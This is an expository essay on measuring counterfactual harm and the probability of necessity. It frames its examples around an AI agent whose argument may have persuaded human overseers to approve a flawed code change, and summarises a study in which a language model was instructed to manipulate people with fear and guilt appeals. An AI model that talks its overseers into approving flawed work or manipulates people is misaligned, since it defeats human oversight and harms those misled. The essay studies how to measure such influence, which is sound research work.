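*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) counts it as harm when a person who succeeds alone would have failed with the system. By this definition, the argument for the flawed code change harms every overseer it persuades, because each would have refused approval without the argument and wrongly approves the change after reading it.

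Under counterfactual monotonicity, a list that contains the right label never harms anyone who would have picked that label unaided. The share of cases with harm is then the share in which the person is right unaided and the list omits the right label. Researchers can calculate this from answers that people gave unaided.

Under interventional monotonicity, the same figure is only a lower limit. The assumption guarantees only that people are wrong no more often with a list that contains the right label than without a list, so such a list might still mislead some people who would have been right alone. The upper limit therefore adds all the cases in which people are wrong alone and the list contains the right label.

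Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between the limits is often large. They wanted to keep harm below a chosen level, such as 1% or 5%. For the noisiest images and one of the image classifiers, the upper limit was about 23% for lists of any length, even a list of every label. A list of every label changes nothing and so harms nobody, but people working alone get about 23% of these images wrong, and the formula counts all of those errors toward the limit.

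The testable version doesn't help with an agent's argument either. It would require the argument not to lower the overall approval rate, which an experiment can check. Models A and B both meet that requirement, so PN could still be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.86.

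## What do models of the overseer's judgement add?

Monotonicity gives PN a single value by ruling out one response type. A structural causal model of the overseer goes further by specifying how she gets from the evidence to a verdict. It therefore determines the answer to every counterfactual question about her, including those about ratings or more than two verdicts. The specification includes a coupling, which no experiment can check.

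### Three steps

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use such models to ask whether patients who died would have lived under different treatment. The calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background factors from what happened.
2. Change the condition and leave the background factors alone.
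3. Recompute the outcome.

To apply this to the code change, suppose overseers' initial doubt is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an overseer says "safe" if her doubt is below 40. Suppose also that the agent's argument lowers everyone's doubt by 30 points. Then 40% say "safe" without the argument and 70% with it, as in the invented experiment.

One overseer read the argument and said "safe", so her starting doubt must have been below 70 (step 1). We take the argument away and keep her starting doubt (step 2). She would then say "safe" only if that doubt was below 40, which has a probability of 40/70, or 57% (step 3). PN is therefore 0.43.

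A second model has the same spread of doubt and the same rule for overseers who don't see the argument. But in this model the argument reassures doubtful overseers and makes trusting ones suspicious, so only those whose doubt started above 30 say "safe" after reading it. As before, 70% approve with the argument and 40% without it. An overseer who read the argument and approved must have started between 30 and 100, and she would have approved without it only if she started below 40. The probability of that is 10/70, so PN is 1 − 10/70, or about 0.86.

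These are Models A and B again, each with a psychological explanation added. The three steps are the same for both, and the answers differ because the assumed couplings differ. An explanation can make a coupling more believable, but the experimental results fit both explanations equally well.

### Ratings and ranks

The most common structural model for ratings from 0 to 100 uses additive noise. In this model, each overseer's rating is the average for her condition plus a personal amount (the noise) that is the same in both conditions. The argument therefore changes every rating by the same amount, as in the earlier example of 20 points.

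Rank preservation is a looser assumption that lets the argument move some ratings more than others, provided that overseers keep their order. Suppose an overseer reads the argument and gives a rating of 80, which is higher than 75% of the ratings in her group. If the rating higher than 75% of those from overseers who did not read it is 62, rank preservation implies that she would have given 62 without the argument. With yes-or-no verdicts and an argument that raises the approval rate, rank preservation reduces to monotonicity.

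*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* shows how much depends on the ranks with an imaginary drug trial. Average health rises from about 7.8 at dose 4 to about 9.7 at dose 6, with the same spread at both doses. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5. If the noise is additive, she would have scored about 6.9 at dose 6. But a model that reverses everyone's rank fits the trial just as well, and under it she would have scored about 12.6. The reversed model implies that the higher dose harms the people who do best on the lower one, even though it helps on average.

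An analyst can assume rank preservation without noticing. Changing the coefficients of an additive model changes its predictions for each dose, but the model still pairs people by rank. The paper also warns against the common claim that one can write a model so that the outcome always rises with the noise "without loss of generality". Writing the model this way is harmless for predicting experiments, but it selects a coupling for counterfactuals.

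Ranks sometimes don't determine a single answer. Overseers often choose round numbers, and if a fifth of them give exactly 80, that fifth may correspond to several different ratings in the other condition. Ranking is also harder when overseers rate more than one thing, such as whether code is correct and whether it is secure. De Lara and Ganassali compare three ways to extend rank preservation to several measurements. The first moves the whole set of ratings as little as possible (in squared distance), the second matches the measurements one at a time in a chosen order, and the third defines ranks for all the measurements together. They agree for a single rating but can disagree for two or more.

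### Three verdicts

Verdicts with no agreed order raise a similar problem. Suppose overseers can also say that they are unsure, and that an experiment gives these invented results:

| | Safe | Unsure | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the argument | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Without it | 40% | 20% | 40% |

What would the overseers who were unsure after reading the argument have said without it?

One model gives each overseer a random number between 0 and 1, which stays the same with and without the argument. With the argument, numbers up to 0.7 mean "safe", numbers from 0.7 to 0.9 mean "unsure", and higher numbers mean "unsafe". Without it, the boundaries are 0.4 and 0.6. In this model, every overseer who was unsure with the argument would have said "unsafe" without it.

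But if we list the verdicts as "unsure", "safe", "unsafe", the numbers up to 0.2 give "unsure" in both conditions, so every unsure overseer would still have been unsure. Reordering the list changes the answer from 0% to 100% without changing any experimental result.

Oberst and Sontag found that some orderings have odd consequences. In their example with four possible outcomes, a patient has outcome 2, and a different treatment would make outcome 3 less likely without changing the probability of outcome 2. Under one ordering, the model implies that this patient would have had outcome 3 with the different treatment. They propose a requirement called counterfactual stability to exclude such cases. For overseers, it means that someone who gave one verdict could have given another only if the change of condition multiplies the other verdict's probability by a larger factor than the first's.

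In the three-verdict example, removing the argument multiplies the probability of "safe" by 0.57 and of "unsafe" by 4, and leaves the probability of "unsure" unchanged. An overseer who said "unsure" with the argument could therefore have said "unsure" or "unsafe" without it, but not "safe".

Oberst and Sontag use a model that satisfies this requirement, the Gumbel-max model. It gives each verdict a score equal to the logarithm of the verdict's probability in the given condition, plus a random amount drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. The overseer gives the verdict with the highest score. This reproduces the probabilities exactly. Economists have long used the model to describe how people choose between options, with the random amounts representing personal tastes. In a counterfactual, the random amounts stay fixed and only the probabilities change.

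An overseer is unsure in both conditions if "unsure" scores higher than each of the other verdicts in both. "Safe" is 3.5 times as likely as "unsure" with the argument and 2 times as likely without it. "Unsafe" is 0.5 times as likely with the argument and 2 times as likely without it. The Gumbel distribution makes the calculation simple, because only the larger ratio for each rival matters:

P(unsure in both) = 1 / (1 + 3.5 + 2) = 0.154

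Of the 20% of overseers who are unsure with the argument, about 77% (0.154/0.20) would still have been unsure without it, and the other 23% would have said "unsafe".

| | Ranked draw (safe, unsure, unsafe) | Gumbel-max | Ranked draw (unsure, safe, unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsure with the argument:** still unsure without it | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| **"Safe" with the argument:** "safe" without it | 57% | 57% | 57% |
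| **"Safe" with the argument:** unsure without it | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| **"Safe" with the argument:** "unsafe" without it | 14% | 36% | 43% |

All three models fit the experiment and satisfy counterfactual stability, so the figure of 77% depends on the Gumbel distribution as well as on the stability condition. In all three, 43% of those who said "safe" would not have said so without the argument. The models differ in how many of those approvals would have been outright rejections, which a safety team might care about more.

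Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when there are only two possible verdicts, so Gumbel-max gives a PN of 0.43 for the original experiment. Their version of monotonicity rules out individual effects in the opposite direction to the average effect. If the argument lowered approvals on average, the model would therefore assume that it persuaded nobody to approve.

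The answer can therefore depend on which traits the model includes. In the earlier example of novices and experts, the argument raised approvals among novices but lowered them among experts. A Gumbel-max model that ignored experience would give a PN of 0.43, while one that included it would give 0.50, because it would assume that the argument can only dissuade experts from approving.

Oberst and Sontag suggest using such models to choose cases for review. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a treatment policy on the records, with blood sugar and diabetes hidden. Standard methods rated this policy above the simulated doctors', although it was worse. The Gumbel-max model's estimate was just as optimistic on average, but the model also produced a counterfactual for each patient. By its estimates, 10% of the patients had died but would most likely have lived under the new policy.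 In one such case, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, a mistake that a doctor reading the chart could have spotted. Similarly, an auditor could use a model of the overseer's judgement to choose which approvals to re-examine, without treating its output as findings.

### Predicting a second opinion

Researchers can check counterfactual predictions about human judgements in one setting. In *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2022) ask what a second expert would have said about a case if someone had consulted her instead of the first. After excluding images on which everyone agreed, they used 20,426 judgements by 114 people about what 1,560 images showed.

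The check works because the experts do not communicate, so asking one doesn't change the other's answer. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this property set invariance. Researchers can therefore collect both answers, hide one from the model, and see whether the model predicts it from the other.

The model sorts people into groups and gives everyone in a group the same Gumbel amounts for a given image. It was compared with a method that ignores the first answer and with another that uses it as ordinary statistical evidence.

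| Share of second opinions predicted correctly | Gumbel-max with groups | Ignoring the first answer | Using the first answer as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of people | 66.8% | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| Same group | 79.9% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| Different groups | 45.1% | 45.1% | 55.2% |

The model did worse than ordinary statistics for people in different groups because it treats their answers as unrelated after accounting for the image's features.

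In this setting, the data can also contradict counterfactual stability. The researchers found 352 violations between pairs of people and ended up with fifteen groups, seven of which contained only one person. So even for a simple task, no single set of Gumbel amounts worked for everyone. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming Gumbel-max when comparing an overseer's judgements with and without an argument, where nobody can look for violations.

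The check is not available there because set invariance fails. An experimenter would need the overseer's verdicts with and without the argument from the same occasion, with neither affecting the other. But the argument is itself a communication, and once she has read it, she can no longer give the verdict she would have given without it. The method could predict what a colleague who had not seen the argument would say about the same code change. That would help show how easy the flaw is to miss, but the colleague has her own background factors, and the question is about the overseer's.

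### Choosing a coupling openly

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* separates the choice of coupling from what experiments can test. It gives each person a hidden score in each condition, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Experiments determine how to convert the scores into outcomes, and the analyst chooses the coupling, which is how a person's scores in different conditions are related.

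For the code change, each overseer would have one score with the argument and one without it. In the simplest version, the analyst chooses only the correlation between the two scores.

| Correlation between the two scores | PN |
|---|---|
| 1 (same rank in both conditions) | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0.70 |
| −1 (reversed ranks) | 0.86 |

This states a hidden assumption as a number that people can debate. Many would expect a positive correlation, since an overseer who is lenient without the argument is probably lenient with it too. That would put PN between 0.43 and 0.60. Someone who thinks the argument mostly alarms trusting overseers would choose a negative correlation. The experiment could not rule out either view.

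### Simulated overseers

A language model can also act as the judge. Unlike a person, it can judge the code change with the argument and then judge it again without the argument, with no memory of having read it. If the same input always gives the same output, these two runs show what the model concludes in each case.

Most language models, however, generate text partly at random. At each step, a neural network calculates the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate procedure called a sampler picks one. Always picking the most probable token would remove the randomness, but Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that this makes the output worse.

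As with a human overseer, repeated runs would establish the judge's chances of saying "safe", but not what it would have said on one particular occasion. To make both runs use the same random numbers, Chatzi and colleagues record the state of the random number generator at each step and reuse it. They point out that fixing the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, is not enough if the inputs differ in length, because the random numbers may no longer line up with the same steps.

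Even when the random numbers are matched between runs, the answer depends on how the sampler turns them into tokens. Suppose the judge answers with a single token, "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe", with the probabilities from the three-verdict example. One sampler uses a single random number and goes down the list of tokens in order, and another uses Gumbel-max. Both samplers would give any particular verdict at the same rate. But among the runs that gave "unsure" with the argument, the share that would still give "unsure" without it is either 0% or 100% for the first sampler, depending on the order of the list, and 77% for the second.

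A software judge would have given a definite verdict without the argument if it had used the same random numbers. We can learn little from that verdict about whether the argument influenced the judge, because a programmer could change it by reordering the vocabulary, without changing the probability of any verdict with or without the argument.

Chatzi and colleagues chose Gumbel-max because it tends to keep the new text close to the original. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same model but infers the random amounts from the finished text, which would help if nobody had recorded them. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), counterfactuals of this kind always make the token that actually appeared more probable. Suppose a judge returns "safe" in 70% of runs with the argument and 40% without it. A fresh run without the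 argument is independent of the earlier one, so PN is 0.60, as it was for overseers with independent verdicts. For runs that returned "safe" with the argument, Gumbel-max raises the 40% to 57%, which lowers PN to 0.43. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, this result is not guaranteed, because a different early word can change every later probability.

Simulating a human overseer also requires an accurate model of that human. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what human evaluators believe an AI system has done, so that developers can interpret the evaluators' feedback correctly. They mention a case in which evaluators rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. In their theory, a fixed function maps the evaluator's observations to beliefs about features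 of the system's behaviour. They suggest using large AI models to construct such functions.

Researchers could run a function like this on the code change with and without the argument, then compare the resulting beliefs. It would give one answer for each condition, because the theory does not include the overseer's attention or mood on the day. They could test each answer against experiments with real overseers, but they could not test whether the same overseer would give one answer with the argument and the other without it. If they added randomness to make the simulation more realistic, they would have to choose a coupling, which specifies how the random draws in the two conditions are related.

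A simulation can still help by predicting verdicts more accurately than the traits in a company's records do. Suppose extensive tests showed that, among overseers whom the simulation matched to a particular reviewer and code change, 99% approved with the argument and 98% approved without it. The argument could persuade at most the 2% who would not approve without it, so PN would be at most about 0.02 under any coupling of the two verdicts.

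## Can the same overseer be tested with and without the argument?

Researchers can't reset a human overseer between tests as they can a software judge. They have to collect her verdicts with and without the argument at different times or on different tasks, and assume that the difference doesn't matter.

### Judging before and after the argument

In the simplest design, an overseer judges the code change, reads the agent's argument, and judges the change again. Her first verdict stands in for Y(0), the conclusion she would have reached without the argument. Suppose we extend the invented experiment so that 500 overseers do this.

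| | Second verdict "safe" | Second verdict not "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict "safe" | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| First verdict not "safe" | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| Total | 350 | 150 | 500 |

The totals match the original experiment, with 40% approving before the argument and 70% after it. But the table also seems to show the response types, which the original experiment could not show. At face value, the argument persuaded 160 overseers and dissuaded 10, so PN is 160/350, or 0.46.

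This reading assumes that, without the argument, every overseer would have given the same verdict twice. But an overseer might have kept thinking about the code and noticed the flaw on her own, or become less careful as she tired. Giving a first verdict can also affect the second. An overseer who has said "not safe" may want to defend that verdict, or being asked again may make her wonder whether it was wrong. For the same reason, her second verdict may differ from the one she would have given if she had seen the argument from the start.

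Researchers can check whether answering first changes overseers' later judgments by having a random group judge only once, after reading the argument. If 70% of that group also approve, answering first made no difference on average, though it may still have moved some overseers towards "safe" and as many away from it.

People's ratings sometimes move in directions that the message cannot easily explain. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people in the United States rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and rated them again. People switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases, and their ratings moved against the AI's stance in 19.3%. Some of these people had misread the response, and the second figure fell to 12.2% when the researchers used the stance participants thought the AI had taken. The remaining cases could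 be backlash or ordinary wavering. The data cannot separate the two because nobody rated a claim twice without an AI response in between. The second slider also displayed the first rating, which may have encouraged people to keep it.

### A second look without the argument

Researchers can measure wavering by having another 500 overseers judge the code change twice without seeing the argument. Suppose 200 of them say "safe" at first. On the second look, 40 of those 200 no longer say "safe", and 40 of the other 300 now do. The approval rate is still 40%, so the argument's average effect is still 30 percentage points. If the rate had risen to 45%, the researchers would have subtracted those 5 points from the rise in the argument group.

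This control group corrects the average, but it doesn't show which overseers would have changed their verdicts anyway. In the argument group, 160 of the 300 overseers who first withheld approval gave it after reading the argument. Judging by the control group, about 40 of those 300 would have approved on a second look without it. Anywhere from none to all of these 40 could be among the 160. So between 120 and 160 overseers approved only because of the argument, and PN for an overseer who switched to "safe" is between 0.75 and 1.

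A before-and-after comparison also misses overseers whom the argument kept from changing their verdicts. The control group shows that between 30 and 40 of the 190 overseers who approved both times would have withdrawn their approval without the argument.

Across the two groups, between 150 and 200 of the 350 final approvals would not have happened without the argument, so PN is between 0.43 and 0.57. This range is narrower than the original 0.43 to 0.86 because the first verdict sorts overseers in the same way as their earlier leaning did.

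Repeat judgements also show how often overseers change their verdicts unprompted. In the control group, 80 of 500 (16%) did. The figure would have been 48% if every overseer had the same 40% chance of approving each time, independently of her last verdict, and zero if each had a fixed verdict. A rate of 16% suggests that most of the variation comes from lasting differences between overseers, unless many of them remembered their first verdicts and repeated them. A longer gap between the two judgements would make them less likely to remember, but would also give their standards more time to change.

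If none of the 500 overseers in the control group changed their verdicts, an overseer's first verdict would be a very good substitute for the missing one, which is the second verdict they would have given without the argument. The researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of overseers would change their verdicts on a second look without the argument, and PN in the argument group would be within about 0.01 of the face-value 0.46.

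Answering first might cause this stability, because an overseer who would have changed her mind repeatedly in private may stick to a verdict once she has submitted it. PN would then describe people who commit to a view of the code before they read the argument. The overseer in the original question read the argument first, and her judgement may have been much less settled.

### Belief flips in a study of AI manipulation

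*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used before-and-after ratings in nine experiments, which tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a stable and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

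Each participant first gave a rating from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported the policy or how much of a hypothetical sum they would put in one fund. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** participants chatted with the model for at least five turns. It had instructions to push them towards one side using manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
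- **Non-explicit steering:** participants had the same kind of chat, but the model had only the hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- **Non-AI baseline:** participants read a set of flip cards that favoured one side.

Afterwards, participants gave a second rating. The researchers counted a "flip" when someone started on the opposite side of 50 from the model or cards and ended on the same side as them. People who started at 50 or already agreed could not flip, so the percentages below exclude them.

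| Share who flipped | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | about 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In public policy and finance, both versions of the model flipped significantly more people than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. In health, only the explicitly steered model beat the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health.

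Among people who already agreed or were neutral, the researchers counted how many moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale. In finance, 49% did so with explicit steering, 42% with non-explicit steering, and 17% with the cards. In health, fewer people moved that far with non-explicit steering (50%) than with the cards (58%).

The study also measured what people were willing to do. In finance, 62% of people with explicit steering and 60% with non-explicit steering staked a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% with the cards. In public policy, about 40% of those who had chatted with the model agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who had not. The conditions did not differ significantly in donations to a campaign group or, in health, in paying for a trial of the supplement or asking to see an adviser.

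More manipulation did not reliably produce more flips. In the policy chats, 30.3% of the model's replies with explicit steering contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% without it, but the flip rates were similar. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. This doesn't show that they backfired, because the researchers did not randomise individual techniques and the model may have used these appeals more on people who were already resisting.

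For each person who flipped, the study records one rating before the chat and one after it, but not what the second rating would have been without the chat. Someone who moved from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, though a person that close to the middle might well have crossed it after a few more minutes' thought. A move from 5 to 45 doesn't count, even though the chat may have affected that person far more.

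The baseline doesn't show what people would have believed without an argument, because the cards were also one-sided and pushed in the same direction as the model would have. The 35% who flipped in finance after reading cards include people the cards persuaded and people who would have changed their minds anyway, in unknown proportions. The comparison therefore measures the effect of chatting with the model instead of reading cards.

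Even for that comparison, the percentages only bound the answer for individuals. Among people who flipped after explicit steering, the same calculation that gave 0.43 to 0.86 for the code change puts the share who would not have flipped with the cards between 0.46 and almost 1 in finance, 0.36 and 1 in public policy, and 0.16 and 0.97 in health. The share who would not have flipped if they had been given neither a chat nor cards could be anything from 0 to 1.

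### Alternating conditions over many tasks

In a medical crossover trial, each patient takes both treatments in random order, usually with a break so that the first can wear off. A single-patient trial alternates the treatments repeatedly in one person. A company could do something similar with an overseer by giving her 40 flawed code changes of similar difficulty and including the agent's argument with a random 20.

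Suppose an overseer approves 14 of the 20 code changes that come with an argument and 8 of the 20 that do not. Her own approval rate is 30 percentage points higher with arguments, and differences between people cannot explain the gap. With only 40 verdicts, however, the 95% margin of error is about 29 points, and reducing it to 10 points would take about 170 code changes in each condition.

Wu and colleagues used a version of this design. Each participant saw AI responses with all six combinations of detail and confidence, in random order and about different claims, so the researchers could compare the combinations within the same person. Their statistical model allowed participants to differ in their general tendency to change their beliefs, but not in how they responded to detail or confidence, so it estimated only the average effects of detail and confidence across participants. There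 were also only two responses per combination for each type of task, which is too few to learn much about one person.

To interpret the 30 points as the average effect of the arguments on this overseer, we have to assume that the code changes in the two conditions are comparable and that reviewing one change doesn't affect how the overseer judges the next. Random selection makes the changes comparable on average, and pairing them by type of flaw makes large chance differences less likely.

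Carry-over is harder to prevent. If the overseer catches the agent in a false claim on Monday, she may be more suspicious of its code on Tuesday, even when no argument comes with it. A break of a few days is long enough for a drug to leave the body, but it won't make her forget that the agent misled her. She might also learn how the software works from the arguments, and so review better without them. If reading arguments lowered her approval rate on changes without arguments from 50% to 40%, and left her rate with arguments at 70%, the measured effect would be 30 points instead of 20.

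Even a perfect crossover trial wouldn't show whether a particular approval depended on the argument. The overseer still gives only one verdict on each code change, so her approval rates of 70% with the argument and 40% without it only place the probability of necessity (PN) for her approvals between 0.43 and 0.86, as in the original experiment.

The design is more informative if her approval rates with and without an argument differ widely. If she had approved only 1 of the 20 changes without an argument, PN for the approvals she gave with an argument would be at least 0.93. Allowing for sampling error, her true approval rate without arguments could be as high as 25%, which would reduce the lower bound to 0.64. This is still a much stronger conclusion about her than the company could draw from the original experiment, provided the approval in question concerns the same kind of code change.

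### Asking what the overseer intends, then randomising

When an experimenter decides who sees the argument, the experiment doesn't show which overseers would have chosen to read it. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a procedure called counterfactual randomisation, which records people's own choices and still randomises what happens to them. The procedure builds on earlier work by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl.

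For the code change, the review software could ask each overseer whether she wants to open the agent's argument, record her answer, and then show or hide the argument at random. This would give approval rates with and without the argument, both for overseers who asked for it and for those who didn't. With the invented figures used earlier, 60% of the overseers who asked for the argument would approve the change without seeing it.

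A company can also get these rates by subtracting numbers in its ordinary records from an experiment's results, but it doesn't need those records if it asks overseers for their choice first. Asking first also works with more than two options. If overseers could choose between the full argument, a summary and nothing, subtraction would leave two unknowns in each equation, but the software could still record each choice and then assign one of the three at random.

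The 60% figure describes how overseers who wanted to read the argument would have judged the change without it. Raghavan and Bareinboim quote Shpitser and Pearl as having ruled out measuring such counterfactual quantities by experiment, because the same person cannot both receive and not receive a treatment. Counterfactual randomisation avoids this problem because the experimenter needs to know only what the overseer would have chosen, not what she would have concluded after getting her choice.

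The procedure works only if the overseer's stated choice matches what she would choose in ordinary work, and if being asked or overruled doesn't affect her verdict. An overseer who asks for an explanation and doesn't get one may become suspicious and examine the code more closely. She would then be less likely to approve than if the agent had never offered an explanation, and the experiment would exaggerate how much overseers who ask for one depend on it.

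If these assumptions hold, the company learns the average effect for overseers who make the same choice. For those who asked for the argument, saw it and approved, PN is between 0.33 and 0.44, the same range that the experiment and records gave together.

### Which counterfactuals an experimenter can sample

Raghavan and Bareinboim ask which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample directly. They call a distribution "realizable" if some sequence of physical actions would draw a random sample from it under every causal model that fits the assumed diagram, whereas identifiability concerns what one can calculate from data already available. The average verdict that openers would give without the argument may not be identifiable when there are several options, but it is realizable if the software can ask for their verdict before they can open the argument.

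An experimenter's basic actions are to select a unit at random, measure one of its features, and replace its natural choice with a random one. Counterfactual randomisation also lets the experimenter change what one part of a system receives without changing the unit's natural choice or what other parts receive.

Their example is a tool that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours, but a car's colour could also affect its speed, because other drivers may react to it. The auditors therefore edit the footage, so that the tool receives a video of a red car when everyone on the road saw a blue one. This isolates the direct effect of colour on the ticket, which an ordinary experiment with differently coloured cars could not do.

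The same approach could be useful in oversight when the agent's argument goes both to the overseer and to a colleague who decides which tests to run. The company could show the argument to the colleague but hide it from the overseer. The company would then learn how the overseer judges the code without the argument, but with the tests her colleague chooses after reading it.

Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that takes a causal diagram, a list of available actions and a counterfactual distribution, and either produces a sample from that distribution or reports failure. They prove that it fails only when no sequence of these actions could produce a sample. Their main physical assumption is that a unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. In the ticket example, a car's colour can enter two mechanisms with different values, because the drivers' reactions and the tool's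 decision are separate processes.

An overseer's two potential conclusions, with and without the argument, both come from judging the code, so sampling them together would require her to judge it twice. She would have to do so even if her intention were recorded first.

Testing the same person again later does not help either. Raghavan and Bareinboim consider a patient who takes a drug and then an antidote that reverses its effects. The patient may have developed a tolerance in the meantime, so they treat a repeat of the experiment as a test of a new unit with unknown characteristics. Similarly, an overseer who returns after a year, having forgotten the argument, may know the programming language better, be less tired, or happen to look at a different line first. These factors are all part of u, so her new verdict may differ from the one she would have given the year before without the argument.

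## Can overseers report what they would have concluded?

The simplest way to find out whether an argument changed an overseer's verdict is to ask her. She may know things that no experiment records, such as whether she had decided before reading the agent's argument. But there are several ways to ask, and they require different answers.

Suppose an overseer thinks the code change is probably unsafe, but says "safe" after reading the agent's argument. Suppose also that without the argument, she would have gone back to the test results and concluded "safe" anyway.

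| Question | What it asks for | Her correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the argument change your mind? | the direction of the change | "yes" compared with her earlier view, "no" compared with what would have happened otherwise |
| What did you think before you read it? | her view at an earlier moment | not "safe" |
| What would you have concluded if you had not seen it? | Y(0) | "safe" |

Only the last question is clearly about Y(0), what the overseer would have believed without the agent's argument. Her earlier view is only a proxy for Y(0), as it is in a before-and-after test, and she may not have had one if she read the argument before forming a view.

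### "Did it change your mind?"

Pollsters often ask people whether some news changed their minds. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. In one, 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him.

Graham and Coppock doubt that the allegations won Moore many votes. They think these voters were saying that they supported him anyway, an example of response substitution, where people answer a question they would rather have been asked. An overseer might similarly say that an argument made her more confident because she is confident.

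To test this explanation, they let a random group of people state how much they supported a politician or policy before asking whether a piece of information had changed their support. If people were using the question about change to express their support, they would have less need to do so after stating it directly. The share reporting any change was 10 percentage points lower in this group. According to the paper's published *Errata*, the difference was 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents.

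### "What would you have thought otherwise?"

Graham and Coppock instead propose a "counterfactual format", in which people first give their current view and then say what they would have answered if they had not known the information.

The researchers tested it with ten pieces of information that most people were unlikely to know already. A random half of the participants saw the information and the rest did not, so the difference between the two groups' first answers measured its average effect. Everyone then answered again for the other condition, which let the researchers compare the effect people believed the information had with the measured one.

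One test was about a little-known Republican state legislator whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. The last two columns show the change in support on a seven-point scale.

| | Asked whether it changed their support | Counterfactual format | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% less likely, 2% more likely | −0.49 | 0.02 |
| Republicans | 24% less likely, 19% more likely | −1.07 | −2.01 |

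The first column suggests that the accusation reduced his support mainly among Democrats. In the experiment, it reduced his support among Republicans, while Democrats gave him little support with or without it. The counterfactual format correctly showed a loss among Republicans but underestimated its size.

In the 20 comparisons (ten pieces of information for each of two parties), the "change" question gave an effect in the opposite direction to the experiment's 12 times, and the counterfactual format did so 3 times. The paper stated that neither estimate was distinguishable from zero in those three cases, but the *Errata* show that this is true of only two. The exception is the Democrats in the table above, who believed that the accusation had lowered their support.

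In 6 of the 20 comparisons, the effect that people reported in the counterfactual format differed significantly in size from the effect in the experiment. *Supplementary materials for Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020) gives the averages behind these comparisons. The table covers the people who had seen the information, since they are in the same position as an overseer who has read an argument.

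| Information | Group | View after seeing it | Guess at their view without it | View of those who had not seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Obama banned torture | Democrats | 4.69 | 4.65 | 3.87 |
| President Trump loosened coal ash rules | Democrats | 3.89 | 4.09 | 4.77 |
| Murder trends are similar with and without the death penalty | Democrats | 4.40 | 4.42 | 3.54 |
| A candidate endorsed Trump | Republicans | 4.90 | 5.02 | 5.87 |
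| A candidate supports charter schools | Republicans | 4.57 | 4.62 | 5.58 |
| A candidate faces a harassment accusation | Republicans | 3.31 | 4.48 | 5.32 |

In all six cases, people's guesses were too close to the view they now held. Democrats who read about Obama's order thought they would have supported a ban on torture almost as strongly without reading about the order, but Democrats who had not read about it were much less supportive. An overseer who made the same mistake would say that she would have approved the code change without the argument, even if the argument was the reason she approved it. If many overseers made this mistake, estimates of PN based on their reports would be too low.

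The other 14 comparisons showed no significant difference, but 12 of them came from a study with only about 100 Democrats and 70 Republicans, which could easily have missed sizeable errors.

The participants who saw the information only after giving a first answer provide some evidence about before-and-after designs. Republicans in this group rated the accused legislator 5.32 before they learned of the accusation and 4.39 afterwards, while Republicans who knew from the start rated him 3.31. Having already given a rating seems to have limited how far the first group lowered it.

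Graham and Coppock also asked people for something very close to their response type. People chose between "support either way", "support, but would have opposed", "oppose either way" and "oppose, but would have supported". For overseers, the equivalent options would be "safe either way", "persuaded", "unsafe either way" and "put off". This format appeared to work less well than the two separate questions. It doubled the share of Democrats who claimed that Joe Biden's scepticism about a sexual harassment allegation had made them more supportive of him, whereas the counterfactual format nearly eliminated such claims.

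### Two tests with real news

Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, compared the two formats in a survey of 5,011 Americans after prosecutors charged Donald Trump in June 2023 with mishandling classified documents. When asked directly, 43% of Republican primary voters said the indictment made them more likely to vote for him in the primary, and 16% said less likely. In the counterfactual format, Republican primary voters put their chance of voting for him at 64.1% on average, and thought it would have been 65.7% if they had not known about the indictment.

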